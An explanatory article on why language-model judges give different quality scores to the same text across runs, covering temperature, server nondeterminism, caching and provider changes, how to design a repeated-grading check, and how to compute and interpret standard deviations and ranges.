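# Run-to-run variation in the quality scores that language-model judges give to generated text

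## What a judge's score is and what grading the same text again measures

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to grade a piece of text. Researchers and companies use judges for text that has no answer key, such as essays, summaries, literature reviews and long answers to open questions. Human experts can grade these too, but they are slow, and few projects can pay them to read thousands of documents. A judge is cheap enough to grade the same document many times, and its scores often differ even though the document hasn't changed. The size of these differences determines how far a single score can be trusted, and whether a small published gap between two AI systems reflects a real difference between them.

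The prompt normally contains the document, a rubric and a scale. A rubric is a written list of the qualities to look for, with some description of what good and bad work looks like. The scale fixes the permitted answers, for instance the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The judge returns a number, often one per criterion, and ordinary arithmetic turns the numbers into a total. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey*, graded machine-written surveys of scientific literature in this way. Their judge, a model named MiMo-V2.5, scored each survey from 1 to 10 on eleven criteria: four for core quality (synthesis and relevance among them), three for writing and four for depth. The total is

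total = 0.4 × core + 0.2 × writing + 0.4 × depth

where each group's score is the plain average of its criteria. Their own system averaged 8.865 for core quality, 8.183 for writing and 7.897 for depth, which gives 8.341. The runner-up reached 8.071. Under this formula, a one-point change on a single depth criterion moves a survey's total by 0.1, and a one-point change on a writing criterion moves it by about 0.07. Several such changes in the same direction would cover the 0.27 between the two systems on any one survey, though averaging over many surveys makes that less likely for the published figures.

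Some judges give verdicts instead of marks. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) splits each reference answer into small claims, about 45 per question on its harder track, and asks three judge models whether a response contains each one. The majority verdict decides each claim, and the score is the percentage of claims passed. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, is stricter and passes a submission only if every relevant part of the rubric passes. One part rated differently can flip the whole result, so two recent models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude-Opus-5.5, each graded the same 52 submissions four times.

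Each complete grading of a fixed document, by a fixed judge with a fixed prompt and settings, is a run. Suppose that a system has written a two-page summary of a report on flood defences, and that a judge grades this summary five times on a scale of 1 to 10. The five runs return

7, 8, 7, 7, 8.

A developer who had stopped after the first run would have recorded a 7 without knowing that the judge could also give an 8. Real judges often vary in this way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 outputs three times each and gave the same score all three times for 68.6% of them. The outputs were eight successive versions of each of 39 tables, and the top-scoring version or versions stayed the same across all three gradings for only 16 tables. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a similar result on MT-Bench, a set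 of open-ended chat questions. The most self-consistent judge tested, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A score such as 7 is usually a single token. At each position, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then moves on to the next position. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) uses the probabilities at the position where the score will appear.

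Temperature controls how random this pick is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, so the token comes from softmax(z/T), where z stands for the logits, in the notation of *Before and After Temperature* (2026). *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that a low temperature concentrates the probability on the few most likely tokens and a high one spreads it out. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge of the flood summary has a 5% chance of writing 6, a 60% chance of 7 and a 35% chance of 8. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them, which gives about 0.5%, 74% and 25%. At temperature 2 they become roughly 14%, 49% and 37%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, here the 7, although in practice small differences between runs can remain.

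In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge graded 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the runs from their mean, averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. Temperature barely affected how well the judge ranked the responses. The correlation between its mean scores and the responses' known levels stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures. This was an easy test of ranking, however, because the responses came from three widely separated levels and each mean averaged five runs.

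Many judges write out some reasoning before they give the score, so chance affects the reasoning too. Each token of the reasoning changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. The reasoning may focus on a missing figure in one run and on the summary's clear structure in another, and the probabilities of a 7 and an 8 will then differ between the two runs.

A judge at a temperature above 0 has a distribution of possible scores for each document, and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a single score as one draw from it. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) argue in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the random seed (the number that determines the sequence of random picks) yields only "fixed randomness", because the judge repeats the same draw each time and that draw may still be unrepresentative. *TrustJudge* (2025)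 shows formally that temperature 0 also loses information, since it keeps only the most likely score and discards the rest of the distribution. A document with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 35% chance of an 8 would receive the same score as one with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 35% chance of a 6.

### The judge's average and the deviation of one run

It helps to write the score from a single run as a sum of two parts:

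X = m + e

Here X is the score, m is the document's long-run mean under this judge, and e is the deviation of this particular run. The long-run mean is the value that the average score would approach if the judge graded the document indefinitely under unchanged conditions. The deviations average out to zero over many runs. With the probabilities supposed above for temperature 1, the flood summary has a long-run mean of

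m = 0.05 × 6 + 0.60 × 7 + 0.35 × 8 = 7.3

A run that returns 8 then has a deviation of +0.7, and a run that returns 7 has a deviation of −0.3. No run can return 7.3, because the scale allows only whole numbers.

Nobody knows m outside an invented example. The average of several runs estimates it, and the differences among the runs are the only evidence about the size of e. A single run gives no such evidence. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) ran each grading three times because "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". The long-run mean also depends on the settings as well as the model. With the same logits, it would be about 7.25 at temperature 0.5 and exactly 7 at temperature 0.

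m is the judge's own average, not the true quality of the document. If there is a correct mark q for the summary, then m = q + b, where b is the judge's bias on that document. Further runs by the same judge average away e but leave b unchanged. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, compares this to a thermometer whose readings agree closely with one another but are always two degrees too high.

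The bias can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On the same essays, the harshest judge's scores averaged 219 points below the most lenient judge's. At most one of those averages can be right, and repeated grading would not have shown which. Neither would correlations with human marks, which were between 0.47 and 0.56 for every judge. Sunkavalli concludes that averaging repeated calls "sharpens a biased number". Measuring b requires an outside standard, such as marks from human graders.

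### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-part sum to a whole benchmark. It models a score as the sum of the tested system's overall average, an effect of the task, an effect of the particular text the system generated, an offset for the judge, and a residual. Four different experiments can produce "variation in the scores" by changing different parts of this sum.

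When a judge grades the same document again, only the run's deviation changes. The resulting variation in scores is the judge spread, as in the five scores for the flood summary.

Generating the document again means asking the system for a new summary of the same flood report. The new text may omit a figure or open more clearly, and its score can change because the text has changed. This variation, the regeneration spread, is a property of the system under test. Shaik and colleagues measured both this and the spread from regrading by collecting three sets of responses from each of three AI systems and having their panel of judges grade each set three times. The standard deviation of the overall accuracy was 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points when the judges regraded the same responses, and 0.25 to 0.45 when the systems generated new ones. (The paper's table labels these columns "Var", for variance,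 but they hold standard deviations.) On those numbers, extra responses are a better use of money than extra gradings. But each accuracy figure pools 5,414 verdicts, so most changes of verdict cancel out, and the figures give little idea of how much a judge varies on one document.

Regeneration does not always add more variance than judge spread. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues estimated the variance from regeneration at zero for two of their five systems, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, against residual variances of 0.66 and 0.83. Besides judge spread, the residual includes any tendency of a particular judge to favour particular texts. A study that regenerates each document and grades every new version once cannot separate the variance due to regeneration from judge spread.

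Changing the judge or the prompt shifts the long-run mean score. When the small model Qwen 2.5 7B judged its own MT-Bench answers, Zhu and colleagues recorded an average of 8.02 out of 10, compared with 5.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. Regrading the answers with Qwen alone would not have revealed this two-point gap. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt wording as a separate source of variance, provided that the alternative prompts keep the same task, rubric and answer format. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the order of the judges from harsh to lenient largely held in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but much less so in English (0.56). *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses "within-judge stability" for repeated runs of one model and "inter-judge agreement" for different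 models.

A judge's scores should vary between documents because some documents are better than others, and their long-run means should reflect this. The raw scores also contain run deviations, sometimes large ones. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated its gradings 50 times and found that 55.3% of the variance in scores lay between questions, while 44.7% came from regrading the same answers. It concludes that a single "8 vs. 9" can't reliably be read as a difference in quality. Its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are small and old by now, so those percentages are a poor guide to current models. If a results table reports a mean of 8.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 across a hundred documents, the 0.6 mostly reflects differences between the documents, unless the paper states that it comes from repeated runs.

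*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a related distinction between "data variance", which comes from the choice of questions, and "prediction variance", which comes from sampling a new answer to the same question. Neither term refers to regrading a fixed answer, so prediction variance is not the same as judge spread.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement science has long had terms for most of this, and the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the field's international vocabulary. Its entry *2.15 measurement precision* defines precision as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. Repeatability is precision when the measurements are made over a short period with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location (*2.21 measurement repeatability*;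 *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*). Reproducibility is precision under conditions that include different locations, operators and measuring systems (*2.25 measurement reproducibility*).

The spread in a judge's scores for the same text measures repeatability, because the measuring system, which consists of the judge model and its prompt, stays the same between runs. Regrading the text with a different model or a reworded prompt tests reproducibility instead. Grading different texts tests neither, because the object being measured has changed.

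Regeneration is harder to classify because what it measures depends on the object being scored. If the object is the document, a regenerated document is a new object, and comparing the two scores tests neither property of the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* treats the system as the object. Each new document then gives another reading of the same object, and the variation between readings could fairly be called the repeatability of the system's score, although it also includes the judge's spread. If a paper reports "repeatability" without naming the object, readers can't tell which of these it measured.

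The date of a run is also one of its conditions. Most judges run on a provider's servers, where a model's name can be an alias that the provider later points to a different model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 of the 1,000 points. One of the twelve judges became unavailable halfway through the study. Runs on one afternoon can measure repeatability, but a rerun six months later measures reproducibility unless the provider still serves the same version. In a note to its definition of reproducibility conditions, JCGM advises that a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not. For a judge, those conditions include the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature, the dates of the runs and whether the system wrote the document again.

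## Setting up a repeated-grading check

In a repeated-grading check, the judge grades the same documents several times with its model version, prompt and settings fixed. The steps, in order, are to freeze the documents, choose a sample, fix the prompt and settings, deal with caches, run the judge k times, extract the scores and record every failure. Most of these steps are needed because factors other than the document can change a score, and each factor needs its own control.

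### Freezing and sampling the documents

Every run should send the judge exactly the same text, so each document and the rest of the prompt should be saved before the first run. A script that calls the system under test again would add variation from regenerating the documents to the result. The saved texts should also be complete. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges grade answers from ten models ten times each, and a length limit had cut off about 13% of the answers on one benchmark. The regradings still compared identical texts, but some of them measured how consistently a judge grades an unfinished answer. Ayyagari also split two-turn conversations and sent the second turn without the first. Verdicts on these second turns were about twice as unstable as those on first turns, so a judge in a check should see everything it would see in normal use.

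When a judge compares two responses, their order is part of the text that stays fixed between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* shuffled the order between its 50 runs. One of its judges favoured the first response on 72% of the questions, so the shuffling probably caused some of the changes in verdict.

The sample should include documents from every system in the comparison and from the whole range of quality, because some documents vary more in score between runs than others do. Scores have little room to vary if the judge gives nearly everything a 9 or a 10, whereas the score of a document on the border between two marks can change at every run. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* took ten responses from each of three levels of sycophancy, the trait under study. The same approach works for quality, and with four systems, taking five documents from each of the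 bottom, middle and top thirds of each system's scores would give a sample of 60.

The scores used to sort documents into top, middle and bottom thirds should come from an earlier grading that doesn't count as one of the runs. Some documents reach the top third through a lucky high score and will tend to score lower next time, so counting the earlier grading would exaggerate the spread. If most real documents are of middling quality, the middle third should get more weight in any overall average.

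### Temperature 0 and its limits

Random token selection is the most familiar cause of differing scores, and the temperature setting controls it if the software specifies one. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute whose judge returns a pass or a fail. The tool called the judge without a temperature or a seed, so the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on items near the pass mark disagreed up to about 50% of the time, roughly the rate expected from coin tosses.

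Tamba then tested the usual remedy, setting the temperature to 0, in an experiment with 690 calls under seven conditions, covering two providers, three tiers of model and five sampling configurations. Temperature 0 made changes of verdict rarer but didn't eliminate them. Even with top-k set to 1, which allows the model to pick only the most likely token, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items changed between runs. The token probabilities must have differed between identical requests, because that setting rules out random picking.

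All seven items were borderline, so this result doesn't indicate what share of verdicts would change in a whole evaluation. It does show that a single run at temperature 0 can't settle a borderline case, and in a safety evaluation a borderline verdict may decide whether a company deploys a model. Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report how much the judge's verdicts vary across repeated runs alongside the scores.

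Some models don't let users set the temperature to 0. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature parameter, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects requests with a temperature of 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, omits the parameter for such models and keeps their results in the temperature-0 column with an asterisk. A reader who misses the asterisk will assume those runs were greedy (meaning the model always picked the most likely token). Recording the temperature as "not settable" is safer.

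A fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical scores across runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not the arithmetic that produces their probabilities. If the check uses a temperature above 0, each run needs a different seed, or it may repeat the same choices.

### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model sums long lists of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can shift its logits slightly.

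*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains that the order of additions changes between identical requests because the batch size changes. A server processes requests from several users together, and the software divides its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size varies with the server's load, so the probabilities for one request depend on how many other requests arrive with it. A common theory blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but He points out that a graphics processor returns exactly the same result when it repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times.

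Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". A judge that reasons before it scores can vary in the same way, since one changed word early in the reasoning can lead to a different score.

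When He replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. A test job slowed from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the method. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a substantial slowdown and suggests that this may be why people use deterministic modes mainly for debugging and verification. A stability check is a small job, so anyone running a judge on their own hardware can probably accept the slowdown.

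Users of a hosted judge can measure run-to-run variation but cannot eliminate it. According to *GYROval* (2026), hosted services currently do not guarantee determinism, and Anthropic's documentation warns that even at temperature 0 "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls".

### Providers and model versions

Several companies may host the same open-weight model using different hardware and software. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by as much as 16.6 points. Routing services such as OpenRouter pass each request to one of these hosts, so two runs of the same judge may run on different systems.

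*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) offers some evidence on whether run-to-run variation matters for grading. Three inexpensive judges each graded the same 200 proofs of olympiad problems four times through OpenRouter, with no fixed seed. Each judge saw a reference solution and returned a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7, with 6 or 7 counting as a pass. Grayzel measured pass-agreement, the share of proofs on which the judge's pass or fail matched a human expert's.

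| Judge | Pass-agreement in the four runs | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.795, 0.820, 0.810, 0.814 | 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.875, 0.863, 0.829, 0.835 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.860, 0.861, 0.898, 0.905 | 0.024 |

One provider handled about 93% of the calls to Gemma, the steadiest judge. Ten providers shared the calls to DeepSeek, the least steady, and none of them handled more than a quarter.

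This is suggestive at most. Grayzel logged the provider of each call but didn't pin any, so the provider effect can't be separated from ordinary sampling variation. The judges are also different models, and some may vary more from run to run than others. With only three judges, the order by number of providers would match the order by spread one time in six by chance, and an SD from four runs is imprecise. Still, pinning a provider and logging which one answered takes little effort, and Grayzel recommends both to anyone who wants a reproducible number.

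The four runs also show that reporting only one can be misleading. GPT-OSS led the main comparison with 0.875, but that was the best of its four results. Its average was 0.851, below DeepSeek's 0.881.

Silent model updates behind an alias are harder to control, and a change of model between two runs will look like run-to-run variation. The remedy is to request a dated version where one exists and save the version name returned with each reply. Ayyagari used aliases and confirmed that each judge's returned version name stayed the same, but notes that a provider can change its serving software without changing that name. Providers also retire models, and one that Ayyagari had planned to include disappeared from the platform during the study.

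Changing the judge does the most harm when different systems end up with different judges. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Claude Opus 4.6 graded sixteen of the tested models and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the other four. Independent judges agreed with the grades on 89–94% of a 100-item sample, which is reassuring about the grades in general. But if one version is more severe than the other, that difference would still raise or lower the four models' scores relative to the rest. If the judge has to change partway through, it's better to regrade everything with the same judge.

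### Caches

A response cache stores the judge's reply and returns it when the same request arrives again, so every run gives identical scores. Evaluation tools often include one to save money. A spread of exactly zero on every document is a reason to look for a cache.

Ayyagari didn't disable the provider's caching. At temperature 0, pairs of runs disagreed on 0.13% of one benchmark's verdicts with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and about 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These disagreements show that the cache didn't answer every repeated request, but occasional cached replies could have lowered both figures, so Ayyagari treats them as lower bounds. If cached replies were more common for Haiku, that would also explain part of the gap between the judges.

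The best way to avoid reused scores is to turn the cache off with a setting or header. If that isn't possible, adding a short random string to the prompt makes each request unique. Because the string changes the prompt slightly, the measured spread will include some sensitivity to wording.

A prefix cache stores the model's intermediate calculations for the opening part of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins in the same way. The model still writes a new reply, but the stored numbers can differ from recalculated ones by a rounding error. *Same Request, Different Answer* tested this effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, to rule out batching and sampling as causes. Repeated runs matched in every token when prefix reuse was off, but when it was on, runs of the small model Qwen2.5-7B diverged in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision and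 in 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits.

Those were long tasks with many steps, where one changed token alters everything after it, so the percentages don't apply to grading. On single-turn mathematics problems, reuse changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

Prefix caching suits language-model judges because every prompt starts with the same instructions and rubric. In normal use, only that shared opening is cached when the judge grades a new document. If a check grades one document five times in a row, the whole document may also be cached for the later runs. Grading every document once before starting the next run, in a new random order each time, is closer to normal use.

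### Production settings or the quietest ones

The settings should depend on the purpose of the check. If the purpose is to find out how much published or operational scores would change if someone repeated the grading, the judge should run with the same temperature, reasoning budget, provider and cache settings that produced those scores. A check at temperature 0 is a poor guide to the variation in a leaderboard whose judge ran at 0.7. If the purpose is to find out how much variation the serving system adds by itself, the judge should run with the settings that produce the least variation, which are temperature 0, one provider and, on private hardware, batch-invariant routines with prefix reuse off.

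In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics answers at temperature 0 and then five times each at 0.4 and 0.8. The average marking error hardly changed. For marking without a model solution, it stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 of the available marks. The paper concludes that temperature is not a meaningful source of variance for these questions, but the average error can stay the same while individual marks change between runs. Checking for such changes requires the scores for each answer.

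*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a group of Arabic language models, describes running each model three times and notes that its judges add no sampling variation because they decode greedily. Differences in server arithmetic could still have changed some grades. The models also wrote new answers for each run, so this effect can't be separated out using the published standard deviations.

Greedy decoding also leaves the judge's distribution over scores unknown, because it keeps only the most likely score. Any remaining variation comes mostly from near-ties, where a rounding error can change which token is most likely. The flood summary may therefore get the same score on every run at temperature 0, even though a single draw at temperature 1 would often give it a different one.

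Temperature 0 can also shift the results. *GYROval* cites the researcher Evan Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may introduce bias or only move the variance into the items' means, where extra runs can't reduce it. Suppose that at temperature 1, a pass/fail judge's probability of passing a document is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the documents. The documents' long-run means then have a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0, documents with a probability above 1/2 always pass and those below it always fail, so the variance rises to 1/4. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, temperature 0 raises the average pass rate from 2/3 to 3/4, because three quarters of the documents have a probability above 1/2.

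If there is money for only one check, it is better to run it at production settings. If production already runs at temperature 0, a second check on a few documents at a higher temperature will show how many of the seemingly stable scores could easily have been different.

### How many documents and how many runs

A check can estimate the average spread, or it can show the whole distribution of scores for particular documents. The average needs many documents with a few runs each. Suppose that there is money for 300 gradings, divided among n documents with k runs each. For each document, calculate the variance of its runs, which is the square of the SD, and then average over the documents. If the run deviations are roughly normal, the standard error of that average is

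√[(τ² + 2q/(k − 1)) / n]

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true run variances across documents, and q is the mean of their squares. Using more runs per document shrinks the second term but leaves fewer documents to divide by. The table is based on an assumed average variance of 0.5 and τ = 0.5, which makes q = 0.5. Its last column gives the chance that a score with a probability of 5%, such as the 6 for the flood summary, appears at least once in the runs on one document.

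| Documents × runs | Standard error of the average variance | Chance of seeing a 5% score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 × 2 | 0.091 | 10% |
| 100 × 3 | 0.087 | 14% |
| 60 × 5 | 0.091 | 23% |
| 10 × 30 | 0.169 | 79% |

Designs with two to five runs estimate the average about equally well. Using thirty runs on ten documents nearly doubles the error in that estimate, but it is the only design here that would usually reveal a rare score.

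*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports 50 runs of GPT-4o-mini as a judge on each of 29 questions. The model departed from its own majority verdict in 13.3% of runs on average, but the median across questions was 4%. Its verdict never changed on eight questions, while on another eight it departed from the majority in more than 20% of runs, reaching 46% on the worst. Because the average describes few of the questions, a user of this judge would do better to find the unstable ones through repeated runs than to add a 13% margin everywhere.

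Five runs are a sensible minimum for most checks, and Ayyagari recommends at least five for any published leaderboard entry. But five runs provide little information about a single document. If a response loses all five comparisons, its true chance of winning could be anywhere from 0 to more than 40%.

The share of documents with identical scores in every run falls as the number of runs increases. A document with a 10% chance of getting the less common of two verdicts on each run will get the same verdict every time in 73% of three-run checks and 35% of ten-run checks. This share can therefore be compared only between checks with the same number of runs.

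A practical plan is to grade 60 documents five times each, then grade six of them another 25 times each, for a total of 450 gradings. The six should come from different systems and quality levels. Choosing the ones that varied most in the first five runs would exaggerate the spread, because some of those documents would have varied that much by chance. The cost is usually modest. Ayyagari made about 3,700 gradings in two pilot studies for roughly $33.

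The runs must also be independent, so each needs a new conversation that contains no earlier score. Some services can return several replies to one request, but these replies come from the same server at the same time, so they capture variation from sampling and miss much of the variation from other sources.

### When to spread the runs over days

If the judge graded every system in one afternoon, repeated runs from a single afternoon are enough to describe those scores. If the real grading spans several days or more, the repeated runs should also cover several days. This applies to a leaderboard that adds new systems each month, or a product test that compares this week's scores with last week's. Spreading out the runs matters even more if the judge is available only through an alias, because the model behind the alias can change.

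Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation services, reports that results from the same judge-based test of a student-assistant chatbot differed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. The variation appeared with judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The company presents this figure alongside its own remedy for the variation. A difference between days is evidence that the date affects scores only if it exceeds the differences between runs on the same day.

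Two runs on each of three days make it possible to separate differences between days from differences between runs on the same day, which one run a day for five days can't do. Running at different hours also helps, because server load changes during the day. Each run should include every system, in mixed order, so that a busy hour or an update doesn't affect only one system.

### Extracting the scores

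The parser, the code that extracts the score from the judge's reply, can also add variation. Suppose that the fifth reply on the flood summary contains "8/10" and the parser picks up the 10. The scores become 7, 8, 7, 7, 10, and their SD rises from 0.55 to 1.30. If the parser instead found no number and recorded 0, the SD would rise even more.

In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro contained no readable verdict. The judge had a very small reasoning budget and sometimes repeated itself until it reached the output limit, before writing its verdict. Structured output, which forces the reply into fixed fields, nearly eliminated these failures. The explanation still came before the verdict, so the judge could reason first. But a forced format can change how a model reasons, so the check should use the same format as production.

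A reply with no readable score should count as missing, not as a low score. Grayzel repeated the calls that produced such replies, under 2% of the total, and did not make up scores for them. Repeating a call is reasonable as long as the log still records the failure, because failures may cluster on long or difficult documents. Ayyagari stopped a sweep whenever more than 1% of the replies in a run were unreadable, a good rule to copy.

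### What to log

Ayyagari recommends publishing the score from every run so that readers can calculate their own intervals. The underlying log needs one row per call, with:

- the document, its system and the run number
- the exact prompt, or a hash that identifies it
- the date and time
- the model name in the request, the version in the reply and the provider that answered
- the temperature, top-k, seed, reasoning budget and output limit, with "default" or "not settable" where that applies
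- the cache settings, and the number of cached tokens if the service reports it
- the full reply and the score that the parser extracted
- every failure and retry, with its cause

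## Computing the standard deviation, the range and the maximum deviation

A finished check produces k scores for each document. The usual measures of their spread are the standard deviation, the range and the maximum deviation. The five runs on the flood summary, which returned 7, 8, 7, 7 and 8, illustrate all three. The mean score is 37/5 = 7.4, so the scores deviate from it by −0.4, +0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and +0.6.

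The standard deviation (SD) is

SD = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1)]

where xᵢ is the score from run i and x̄ is the mean of the k runs. For the flood summary, the squared deviations add up to 1.20. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.30, and the square root of that is 0.548. The SD estimates the typical error of a single run, which matters most to someone who will grade each document only once.

The range is the highest score minus the lowest, here 8 − 7 = 1, so it is the largest difference between any two runs. The maximum deviation is the largest value of |xᵢ − x̄|, here 0.6. This is the largest error that could come from using the score from one of these runs in place of their average.

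The divisor is k − 1 because the deviations are measured from the runs' own mean, which fits those runs better than the judge's long-run mean does, so dividing by k would make the variance too small on average. For the flood summary, dividing by k gives an SD of 0.490. The SD computed with k is 5% smaller than the one computed with k − 1 at ten runs, 11% smaller at five and 18% smaller at three. In Python, NumPy's standard deviation function divides by k by default, while the one in pandas divides by k − 1, so two papers can report different SDs for identical scores.

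The probabilities assumed earlier for the flood summary (5% for a 6, 60% for a 7 and 35% for an 8) imply a true SD of √0.31 = 0.557. The SD of the five runs was very close to this, but mostly by luck.

### How the measures limit one another

Suppose that two of three runs give a document the same score and the third gives a score d points higher. The range is d, the maximum deviation is 0.667d and the SD is 0.577d. On a whole-number scale, if a document's scores never differ by more than one point, the three runs either all agree or split two to one. The SD is then either 0 or 0.577 and gives no information beyond the range. If a paper reports an average three-run SD of 0.12 on such a scale, and no document's scores differed by more than one point, then the scores of about 21% of the documents varied between runs, because 0.12/0.577 = 0.21.

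With more runs the measures have more freedom, but the range R still sets limits on the other two.

| Runs | Possible SD | Possible maximum deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50R to 0.58R | 0.50R to 0.67R |
| 5 | 0.35R to 0.55R | 0.50R to 0.80R |
| 10 | 0.24R to 0.53R | 0.50R to 0.90R |

For a given range, the SD is smallest when one run is at each end and the rest are halfway between, and largest when the runs are split as evenly as possible between the two ends. The flood summary is at the upper limit. These limits can be used to check a published table. If five runs on a document have a range of 1 and an SD of 0.7, either someone has made a mistake or the two figures describe different things.

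The maximum deviation can't exceed (k − 1)/√k times the SD, which is 1.15 SDs for three runs, 1.79 for five and 2.85 for ten. A common outlier rule flags any value more than three SDs from the mean. With ten runs or fewer, this rule can never flag a score, even if nine runs return a 9 and the tenth returns a 1.

### Ranges from different numbers of runs

The range tends to grow with the number of runs, even when the judge's consistency doesn't change, because each extra run is another chance of an extreme score. For normally distributed scores, Oregon State University's *Publications and Resources on Statistical Process Control (SPC)* lists the expected range as 1.69 times the true SD at three runs, 2.33 at five and 3.08 at ten. At fifty runs it is 4.50 times the true SD. A ten-run range is therefore about 80% larger on average than a three-run range, so comparing the two would tend to make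 a judge tested with ten runs look less consistent than an equally consistent judge tested with three. The maximum deviation also tends to grow with the number of runs.

When a paper reports only ranges, the SD can be estimated by dividing the average range by the factor for that number of runs. This conversion is less accurate for coarse scales. The flood summary's probabilities give expected ranges of 0.83 at three runs, 1.10 at five and 1.39 at ten, which convert to SDs of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45, all below the true 0.557. When the individual scores are available, it is better to compute the SD directly from them.

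### How little a few runs reveal about the SD

An SD from a handful of runs is a rough estimate and tends to be too low, because large deviations are rare and a short series of runs will often contain none. According to *Statistical Techniques* (2019), a guide for calibration laboratories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measurement scientists have generally found that "a few measurements appear to be more precise than they really are".

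The table combines Oregon State University's correction factors with the confidence intervals in *Confidence interval of a standard deviation*, a help page from the statistics software maker GraphPad. Both assume that the scores are normally distributed.

| Runs | Average SD ÷ true SD | 95% interval for the true SD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.886 | 0.52 to 6.29 times the estimate |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.60 to 2.87 times |
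| 10 | 0.973 | 0.69 to 1.83 times |
| 25 | 0.990 | 0.78 to 1.39 times |

Dividing an SD by the factor in the middle column removes the average shortfall but does little to narrow the interval, whose width is the larger problem. The interval is calculated from a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which (k − 1) × SD² / (true SD)² follows when scores are normal. With five runs, this quantity falls below 0.484 in 2.5% of checks and above 11.14 in another 2.5%. Solving for the true SD gives limits of √(4/11.14) = 0.60 and √(4/0.484) = 2.87 times the estimated SD.

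For the flood summary's SD of 0.548, the interval runs from 0.33 to 1.57. Five runs are too few to tell whether the judge would seldom be more than one grade from its own average, as an SD of 0.33 implies, or would quite often be two grades away, as 1.57 implies. The coefficient of variation is the SD divided by the mean, so it is uncertain too.

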